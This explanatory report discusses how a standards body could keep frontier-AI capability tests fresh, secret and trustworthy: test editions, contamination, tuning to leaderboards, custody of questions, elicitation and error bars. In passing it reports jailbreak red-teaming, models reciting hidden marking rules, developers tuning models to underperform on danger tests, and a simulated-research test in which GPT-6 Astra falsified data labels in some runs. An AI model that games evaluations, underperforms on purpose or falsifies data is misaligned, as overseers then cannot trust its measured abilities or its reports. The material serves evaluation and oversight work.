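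Another method is to test a model on material that appeared after its training. LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems from after its training data ends, which it can't have memorised. The contest organisers write the problems, which keeps costs low, but somebody has to keep collecting them. The sixth release, from 2025, has just over 1,000 problems and stops in April of that year, so none of them is new to a model trained on data from 2026. The evaluator also has to trust the developer about when the training data ends.

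Hacking tests are well suited to regular rebuilding because security researchers keep finding new software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. On a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder. The two scores alone do not show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for judging how dangerous the model is.

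Evaluators can also have a computer program generate the tasks. They write a template, and the program fills in the details, works out the correct answer and checks that the task is solvable. Reasoning Gym, an open-source project from 2025, has more than 100 such generators with adjustable difficulty. Writing a generator takes skill, but each new task then takes almost no work. However, the program changes only the details of a task, not the idea behind it. Developers can also train a model on millions of tasks from the same generator, and Reasoning Gym's makers designed it for training. A program could rename the machines in Zero Energy and move the files around, but it could not do the five months of security design.

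The last method is to have people or other models search for ways to make the model fail. Evaluators confirm each failure, work out its cause, and add the attack to a permanent set that they run on every later model. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Its account of the safeguards describes using automated attackers to find jailbreaks that work across many requests, and its safety overview describes retesting GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

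Searching for attacks takes either skilled people's time or a lot of computing power, and the results depend on how hard the attackers try. A company can train its next model to resist the attacks it already knows about, so a high refusal rate on old attacks is weak evidence that the model will refuse new ones. A standards body should report how many hours and tokens the attackers used, and give separate results for old and new attacks.

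Hacking tests cost far more to build than to run. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of five months of specialists' work. Most of a testing budget should therefore go to writing new tests. The difference may be smaller in biology, because each trial with human novices is expensive.

### Comparing scores from different editions

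Suppose a model scores 73% on one edition of a test and 50% on the next. If nobody has changed the model, the new questions must be harder. But when a different model takes each edition, the scores alone don't show whether the questions or the models changed. Exam boards have the same problem with candidates who sit different papers, and many of them solve it with item response theory. A common version gives the chance that a model answers a question, or "item", correctly as

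P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

A model with ability θ = 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, chance of correctly answering an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. If the difficulty rises to b = 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(0)), or 50%. The model's expected score falls by 23 percentage points even though its ability has not changed.

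The formula uses only the difference between a model's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b. If every model were one unit more able and every item one unit harder, all the scores would stay the same, so a completely new set of items can't be placed on the old scale by itself. Evaluators link the new edition to the old scale by reusing some items, called anchor items, from the old edition.

Suppose the first edition has 100 items with b = 0. The second keeps 20 of them as anchors and adds 80 new items of unknown difficulty. Our model gets 73% of the anchors right and 50% of the new items, or about 55% overall. Evaluators already know that the anchors have b = 0, so 73% on them means θ is still 1. Since a model with θ = 1 gets half the new items right, those items have b = 1. If a later model gets 73% of the new items right, its ability is 2, and it would have scored about 88% on the first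 edition.

This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. Suppose the body gives full testing to any model that scores 73% or more on the first edition. A model that would just reach that threshold scores only 55% on the harder second edition. If the threshold stays at 73%, that model avoids full testing, so developers would have good reason to welcome a harder test. To keep the rule equally strict, the body has to define the threshold as a level of ability and work out the matching percentage for each edition, which is 55% for the second.

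One model's answers to 20 anchors would be too few in practice, because they leave an uncertainty of about half a unit in θ. Evaluators can do better by running a panel of older models on both editions. This works because stored models don't change between editions, unlike school pupils, who learn between exams. Models with downloadable weights are convenient for the panel because no company can withdraw the evaluators' copies.

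Anchors also become less reliable over time. If the answers leak into training data, a model with θ = 1 might get 88% of the anchors right. Evaluators would then estimate its ability as 2, and from its 50% score on the new items they would conclude that those items have b = 2. Every later model would then look one unit more able than it is. Evaluators should drop any anchor that suddenly becomes easier for some models when other items of similar difficulty do not, because its answer may have leaked.

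The formula also explains why a saturated test is uninformative. An item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the chance of a correct answer. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. For a model with θ = 5 and an item with b = 0, P is 99.3% and the information falls to about 0.007. Evaluators would need nearly 40 times as many of these items to measure the model as precisely as they could with items it has an even chance of getting right.

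AISI uses something close to anchors. In its July comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it scored every model on a fixed set of 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks so that it could include older results. It then checked this choice by running all 96 tasks with a larger token limit, and each open model still matched the same closed models. But only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the fixed set will saturate first.

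The institute also measures difficulty by how long a human expert needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This scale doesn't depend on any earlier edition, but AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. AISI also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. Item response theory in this form has the same weakness, because it describes each model by a single ability. A body should therefore keep separate scales for fields such as hacking and biology.

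None of this works well for a large range like Zero Energy, which amounts to a single test item. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra reliably solves that range, but they cannot place the model on a scale. A body needs many short tasks to track the trend, and a few ranges to find out what a model can do when it has to combine its skills.

### A quarterly cycle

Hassabis suggested renewing the tests every quarter, but did not say how. The table sets out one workable calendar for a 13-week quarter.

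| Weeks | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Anyone, including developers, auditors and government agencies | They propose new tests or report faults in old ones, and a technical panel without developers' employees chooses what to pursue |
| 3–7 | The body's staff and outside specialists | They write the items and check that each one has a correct solution |
| 8–9 | Two outside laboratories | They pilot the items on a panel of older models, and human experts try a sample |
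| 10 | The body's statisticians | They estimate the difficulty of each item, check the anchors and work out the new thresholds |
| 11–13 | The technical panel and developers | The panel freezes the edition and publishes the rules and changes, and developers check that their models run in the test software |

Zero Energy would not fit this calendar. If a range takes five months to build, the body has to start about two quarters ahead, and it needs at least two teams to finish one every quarter. The small tasks could change each quarter, and the ranges could change whenever new ones are ready.

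The body should retire tests from the frontier set according to a rule published in advance. For example, it could retire a test once models from two different developers solve it in at least 95% of attempts. Under this rule, Zero Energy would stay for now because both models that solved it are OpenAI's, but the body would start building a replacement after the first model solved it. A retired hacking test would still be useful for evaluating weaker models. The body should also withdraw a test immediately if its answers leak or evaluators find that it is faulty.

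Each result needs a label that gives the edition of the test, the version of the procedure and the exact version of the model. The two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones show why the model's name is not enough. The procedure matters as much as the model version. OpenAI used to report results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while Anthropic used all 500 and averaged over 5 attempts for one model, 25 for the next and 5 again for later ones. Readers compared these numbers despite the different methods. With proper labels, repairing the Zero Energy router would change the test from edition 1.0 to 2.0, and nobody would list results from both in one column. Correcting a spelling mistake might change it to 1.1, once a pilot had confirmed that scores stayed the same.

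Some dangers need a new test before the next quarter. Suppose that in week 5 criminals use an AI agent to hack hospitals in a way that no current test covers. The body's director and two members of the technical panel could order an emergency test. Within ten days, staff would build a small version of the attack and try it on several older models. They would then run it on every model under review and on released models that seem capable of the attack.

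The test would carry the label "provisional" and expire after the next full cycle unless the panel adopted it. Nobody would yet know how often it raised false alarms, so after a bad result, a second laboratory should repeat the test before the body asks for a delay.

### Fresh tests and stable rules

Developers have good reasons to want a test that stays the same. Training and preparing a frontier model takes months, and a company may design its safeguards around one edition of the test, then find that the next edition covers something else. Frequent changes would also raise the certification costs that start-ups already fear. And fixed rules guard against the political favouritism that worries Amodei, because an official can't rewrite the test to fail a particular company's model.

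The argument against fixed standards is that models would soon outgrow them. If a standards body had adopted The Last Ones in April as its only hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have counted as dangerous in December. But the body could not have distinguished a model that attacks a small undefended network from one that takes over a hardened network, and companies defending their networks need to know the difference.

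Formal standards committees would struggle to keep pace. In March 2025 NIST announced its "zero drafts" project to speed them up. NIST writes a preliminary standard with public comments and then hands it to the usual committees. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes the planned draft on AI testing and sets a September deadline for comments, six months after the announcement. NIST then had to write the text, collect more comments and submit the draft to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposed the draft and its international counterpart accepted it, the normal process of reaching consensus would begin. International standards commonly take about three years from proposal to publication. By comparison, models took seven months to go from the first success on The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, to 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, another.

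NIST's planned standard would define terms such as testing and validation, explain what each can establish, and help organisations choose suitable methods. Slow committees can do this work well, because the meaning of "validation" does not change when a new model comes out. NIST deliberately left out specific methods because the field is "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization", so even the finished standard would not specify which hacking test to run or how many attempts to allow. NIST also warned that results apply to a particular time and often show only what is likely.

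The case against fixed standards is therefore strong for test questions but much weaker for the rules around them. A standards body could keep its list of risks, danger thresholds, reporting format and calendar stable for two or three years, and change the questions every quarter. Developers would then know the rules in advance but not the questions. The body should also judge each model by the edition in force when the developer submitted it, with emergency tests as the only exception. If the thresholds are properly matched across editions, a developer gains little by rushing to submit a model before the edition changes.

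Emergency tests still burden developers, who cannot plan for them. The body can limit this burden by publishing its reasons for each test and reporting every year how many it ordered and how many the panel later adopted. If the panel rejects most of them, the director is using the power too freely. The regular cycle does not cover a subject adequately if the panel adopts several emergency tests on it each year.

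## How can secret tests be kept secret and still be trusted?

New questions are of little use if developers already know them. Hassabis does not say how the standards body would keep its held-out tests secret, or why anyone should trust a test they can't read.

A secret test can lose its value in two ways. Its questions or answers may get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer may also submit one version of a model after another and keep whatever scores well, tuning its models to the score without seeing a question.

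Tests of dangerous abilities need secrecy for an extra reason. A low score makes release easier, so a developer could use leaked questions to train its model to fail or refuse them, even though the model could still answer similar ones.

### Contamination

One way to measure contamination is to rebuild a test with new questions and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model, and a second group solved them to catch mistakes. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 were kept and became GSM1k.

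The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8 percentage points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the best models of the time scored about the same. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems also tended to lose more accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap like this could also appear if the new problems are harder in some way that nobody checked. People found the new problems slightly easier, which counts against that explanation, though models and people don't always struggle with the same things.

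In 2024, contamination looked like a problem mainly for weaker models. Newer evidence suggests that GSM8K had become too easy for familiarity with its problems to matter. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn existing problems into templates with changeable numbers, plus a program to work out each answer. It then tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original problems and fresh versions.

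Average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and every model did worse. It fell by 7.1 points on the 2025 AIME, which had been public for less time. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K or on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as the AIME but much less widely used.

The fresh versions are variations on old problems, so changing the numbers might have removed a shortcut and made a problem harder for anyone. The steady scores on Beyond-AIME make that less likely, because its problems went through the same process. The difference between the two AIME years is also better explained by familiarity with the old problems, though each year has only 30 problems. An error of 14 points matters to a standards body because it could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

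*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found models reciting test questions. The researchers used base models, which have been through pre-training but little else. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

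When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last of four models, and its average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6. This penalty is harsh because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Its real ability is likely between the two figures.

The same study also looked for leaked marking rules by asking models to list their instructions for tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer agents. On 34 of 66 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden marking scheme. Its predecessor did so on 6. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them. In one task, to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges the marker would check, which the instructions never mentioned. Hiding the marking scheme during a test doesn't help if the model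 has already learned it.

A model may also remember a question it could have answered anyway, so nobody can tell from a score alone how much of it is due to memory. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from public code, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found clear signs of leaked knowledge on more than 65% of them for every model it examined. Yet *BenchChecker* (2026) found that the effect of contamination on the share of tasks solved shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025. Both can be true, since a strong model may remember a bug and also be able to fix it unaided. OpenAI still gave up on the benchmark in February 2026, calling it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

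### Tuning to the score

Suppose a test has n = 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the body reports a score for anything a developer submits. A program that guesses at random would score 50% on average, but its score on these particular questions varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), or about 1.6 percentage points.

If a developer submits k = 100 independent guessers, the best will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average and score 54%. Ignoring a constant factor, picking the best of k independent tries inflates a score by roughly

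√((log k)/n)

The logarithm grows slowly, so 400 guessers instead of 100 would raise the best score by less than one more point.

The developer can do much better by using each score to build its next submission, which statisticians call adaptive use. It takes the same 100 guessers and reverses every answer of any that scored below half, so a guesser that scored 48% now scores 52%. The 100 guessers now average 51.3% on these questions. The developer then submits one more program, which answers each question by majority vote of the 100.

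On a typical question, right votes now outnumber wrong ones by an average of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time. The vote scores 60% on the secret test, and on any new set of questions it would score 50%. This kind of inflation grows roughly as

√(k/n)

In this example the constant factor is about 1/π, which gives 10 points. With 400 reports the vote would score about 69%.

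The developer only needed to know whether each guesser scored above or below half. A body that reports only "pass" or "fail" can therefore still reveal a lot about its test if the pass mark is close to the scores. Adding questions reduces the inflation, but the body would need about 100,000 questions to keep it to one point after 100 reports.

The example of random guessers shows how wrong a score can be when there is no skill behind it. Developers don't submit random guessers, but they do produce many versions of a model and adjust their training after each result. In practice the damage is often small. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle and found little overfitting of this kind. But the stakes are higher when a score decides whether a company can sell its product.

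The Ladder, a rule that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in 2015, limits what a developer learns from each report. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score. Suppose the best so far is 50% and the step is 3 points. Two sets of guesses that score 48% and 52% get the same reply, so the developer can't tell which set to reverse.

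Blum and Hardt proved that, for k reports on a test of n questions, the error in the best score the Ladder announces is at most about the cube root of log(kn)/n, so this limit depends on the number of reports only through its logarithm. With 1,000 questions and 100 reports, the limit is about 23 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee for a test of this size. The Ladder also suits competitions better than certification, because a developer whose model does not set a new best gets no score of its own.

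The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues also published in 2015, gives every model a score. The organiser keeps a practice set that developers can see and a secret set of the same kind. If a model does about equally well on both, the organiser reports only the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the secret questions. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, the organiser reports the secret score with a little random noise added, and counts this towards a limit on such reports.

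Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A model that scores 71% on the practice set and 70% on the secret set gets the reply "71%". A model that scores 71% and 58% might get the reply "59%", and this uses up part of the budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser retires the secret set. Honest developers can therefore use the test many times, because only overfitting uses up the budget.

This is the better rule for a standards body, but it depends on the practice set. If practice questions leak into everyone's training data, most models will do worse on the secret set than on the practice set, and the budget will soon run out. For some subjects, such as making pathogens, the body could not safely publish realistic practice questions, so it would have to limit the number of submissions instead.

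### Private tries at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organisers turn the votes into a ranking that developers like to advertise. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that developers could still tune their models to it.

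They drew on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. A few companies could enter several unreleased versions at once under false names and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 versions in the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more in a separate ranking for images. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

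To find out how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with an uncertainty of about 20 points, so the difference was luck, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This live experiment is better evidence than the paper's simulations of entering more versions, which give inconsistent figures for the gain (about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 from 20 in another).

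Companies with more entries also got more data, because a company that serves a model through its own interface receives every prompt the Arena sends to it. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. When Singh and colleagues made Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning material, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

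Several of the authors work for Cohere, a developer that had complained to the organisers about how often its model appeared, so they had an interest in the outcome. The organisers replied that they had described their pre-release testing publicly, and that it made no sense to list scores for models that nobody could try. Their reply is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose which result to publish.

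Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A standards body could protect trade secrets by holding back the scores of unreleased models until launch, then print the number of versions tested beside the result. On a test of a dangerous ability, where companies want low scores, a company with 27 similar versions could release the one that happened to score just below the threshold. The body should therefore judge closely related versions by their highest score, unless the developer can explain the difference.

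### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and Epoch kept almost all of the problems secret so that models could not train on them. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

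At about the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only afterwards. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

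When OpenAI announced its score of 25%, Epoch was still preparing a further set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so no outsider could check the score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10%. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime.

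No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on them can use them to compare versions of its model and decide what to work on next, which is enough to inflate the score. A standards body that consults the labs about its early tests, as Hassabis suggests, would run the same risk. It should treat any question a developer has seen as practice material. It should also own its questions, tell the question writers who is funding the work before they start, and have a set of unseen questions ready before anyone announces a score.

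### Custody of the questions

The body should ask outside experts to write the questions. Each expert should see only a small part of the test and declare any work for a developer. Writers also need to keep their drafts out of commercial chatbots, because entering a question sends it to a developer. For the same reason, the body should pilot its questions on downloadable models that run on its own computers.

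The body can encrypt finished questions and store them on machines without an internet connection, keep the answers elsewhere, and require two people to unlock either. As another precaution, Zhang and colleagues kept a small number of finished problems in reserve and never sent them to any developer. If a later model does better on the questions in use than on the reserve, the questions in use have probably leaked.

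The hardest decision is where to run the model. The easiest way to test a closed model is through its developer's interface, but this sends every question to the developer's servers in readable form. The developer can store the questions, pay experts to answer them and train its next model on the results. If it recognises the evaluator's account, it could also serve a more cautious version of the model. Zhang and colleagues had to send their whole test to several developers this way, and could only say they believed that developers don't usually train on such data.

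| Where the model runs | Who can read the questions | Who holds the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary interface | The developer | The developer | Questions remain in the logs unless the developer deletes them |
| Isolated machines at the developer's site, with an inspector present | The inspector | The developer | The developer owns the machines and could have altered them |
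| The body's own data centre | The body | The body | Thieves could steal a very valuable model |
| A secure enclave, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip works on it | The body | The developer | Researchers have broken several enclave designs, and complex tests are hard to run inside one |

If the body has to use the developer's interface, a contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, and an inspector can check the logs. Mixing in thousands of decoy questions gives only limited protection, because the developer can store and train on all of them. Once a model is released, evaluators can use ordinary customer accounts so their questions look like everyone else's. This doesn't work before release, when nobody else is using the model and the evaluator is easy to spot.

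The body could trace leaks by giving each developer slightly different wording of the questions. If ERNIE can reproduce the misspelling "examble", another model may reproduce one that the body sent to only one company. This works best for questions that a model recites in full, and a careful developer could remove the marks by rewording every question.

The safest policy is to assume that any question sent through a developer's interface is no longer secret. The body would then use cheap, computer-generated questions for routine tests through the interface and save the expensive ones for isolated machines or its own data centre. It would retire each set on the ordinary renewal schedule, or sooner if it found signs of a leak or had issued all the score reports allowed for that set.

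### NIST's blind tests

NIST has handled many of these problems for years in its tests of face-recognition software. It uses photographs the developers have never seen, including visa pictures and police mugshots. NIST's Patrick Grother called this "the gold standard for doing testing because it reduces the opportunities to cheat" in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

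A developer sends NIST a finished program, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The rules in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019) forbid the program to learn from the test pictures or contact any outside computer. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports. Before the real test, the developer and NIST both run the program on a few sample images and compare the output to confirm that NIST has the program the developer meant to send.

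NIST lets developers submit one program every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune to the test data. At that rate, a company that spent five years attacking a 1,000-question test with the majority-vote trick would gain only about 4 points. NIST's tests are also far larger. For a December 2019 report, NIST ran nearly 200 programs on more than 18 million images.

A company also cannot hide a bad result. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes every result with the company's name, and a company can withdraw only before NIST receives its program. This prevents the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found at Chatbot Arena.

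In July 2026 NIST extended the idea to general AI models with a voluntary programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's road map (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers bring a useful task and an original dataset that nobody else can get, and learn how well leading models perform on the task. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others. NIST publishes each model's name, its score and the uncertainty in that score.

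In the first three tests, a model must interpret images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one has 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), one has 10,000 on human genetic variants, and one has 3,000 on recognising public emergencies. NIST had results for only one model at launch. The evaluation period starts in August, according to the schedule on NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. The programme is meant to grow in four phases to hundreds of tasks.

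NIST's *FAQs* say that NIST will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not classified. They also say that results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. None of the three tests covers a dangerous ability, so AITE is mainly useful to a standards body as a working example of how to handle other people's secret data.

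The body could immediately copy the face-recognition rules that limit submissions and ban withdrawal, but it should take custody of models only when its security is at least as good as the developers' own. A face-recognition program runs on ordinary servers, and its theft would mostly hurt the company that made it. A frontier model needs a large cluster of expensive chips, and a thief could use it to attack other people.

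### Checking a test that nobody can read

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. After OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but its own audit later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI could find this out because it could read the tasks. A developer that failed a secret test with the same faults might have no way to show that the questions were wrong. The body could also change the questions after seeing the results, to help a friendly company or hurt an unpopular one.

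A sealed commitment would prevent the body from changing the questions unnoticed. Before testing starts, the body runs each question, with its answer and a long random number, through a standard program called a hash function, and publishes the string of characters it produces. Nobody can work out the question from the string, and the random number stops people from testing guesses. Changing even one letter of the question would produce a different string. When the body later publishes the question, answer and random number, anyone can run them through the same program and check that the strings match. The body should commit to its scoring rules in the same way.

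Published fingerprints let outsiders check that the questions haven't changed, but not whether they are any good. To let outsiders judge quality, the body can publish a sample of the questions after each round. It should choose the sample by a public lottery held after it publishes the fingerprints, because otherwise it could show only its best questions. Releasing 30 questions from a set of 600 would use up 5% of the set.

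A second panel that had no part in writing the test can check questions that the body does not want to publish. It would solve a random sample without seeing the official answers, then compare its answers with them. If the panel checks 60 questions and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the whole set are faulty. It would almost certainly notice a test as bad as SWE-Bench Pro. Cheng and colleagues did something similar, and their experts found no errors in 209 newly generated problems, which puts the likely error rate below 1.4%.

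The panel could also hear appeals from developers that dispute a result. It could read the model's answers and decide whether the marking was fair, without showing the developer the questions. If the panel found a faulty question, the body would remove it and rescore every model that took the test.

Finally, the body can publish test sets as it retires them. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open-source models of different origins had scored 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. A fixed date matters because an organisation that has made embarrassing mistakes can always find a reason to wait. Developers can train on published questions, so the body would have to keep back the anchor questions that link one edition to the next, and any retired test it still uses on weaker models.

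Some questions should never be published. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain dangerous instructions, and some government tests are classified. The public can still check the fingerprints and see how many faults the second panel found, but it has to trust the panel on the rest. So at least some of the panel's members should come from outside both the body and the industry, and they should be allowed to say publicly that a test is bad even when they can't reveal why.

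## What does passing a test show?

Finding a dangerous ability in a model is much stronger evidence than failing to find one, even if the test is fresh, secret and free of mistakes. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a model that doesn't break in may lack the ability or may just have run out of time, lacked a tool, refused the request or had bad luck.

A success can also mislead, as when the misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave models a shortcut. But an evaluator can read the record of a successful run to see how the model succeeded, whereas no record shows what a model would have done with more help.

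### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance. The evaluator might supply better tools, allow more attempts or pay for more computing time, usually counted in tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much difference this makes. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

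| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from extra tokens | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
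| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from extra tokens on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The last column is generous because a model got credit for its best answer even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. In half of the runs, the software also showed the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

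How many attempts a test should allow depends on the risk being tested. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked and can try again, so a hacking test should allow many attempts with feedback. A patient who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of five answers is right, so the first answer matters most.

Models do much better on hacking tests when they can use more tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

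A low token limit hides the most serious abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Developers know how to get a model to perform well when they want a high score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that re-running tests under different conditions is quick and helps a company's marketing. On a test of a dangerous ability, the same company would gain from trying less hard.

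The standards body should therefore do its own elicitation, which can mean raising the budget in steps until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the body should report it as a minimum. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their tools simple, so an attacker with software built for the job could exceed even their highest scores. A pass also becomes less reassuring over time, because tokens get cheaper and criminals may later be able to afford a budget that only a government can afford this year.

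### Error bars

A test samples a few of the tasks a model might meet, so its score is an estimate. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

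Readers can't calculate the error bar on a test score without knowing how many items the test contained. Reuel and Hardy complained to Fortune that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, did not give this number for an internal test of hallucination.

The formula breaks down when a model never fails. With p = 100% the standard error is zero, as if 20 clean runs proved that the model was perfect. A better method asks how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record surprising. If a model fails at rate f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for large n, a failure rate of about

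3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. An evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses.

Even with a large sample, a test result applies only to the conditions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models, in which Astra had to label data for a simulated research project. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the 3/n rule, the rate under those conditions is below 0.015%. When the prompts left out this explanation, Astra falsified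 labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), more than ten times that limit.

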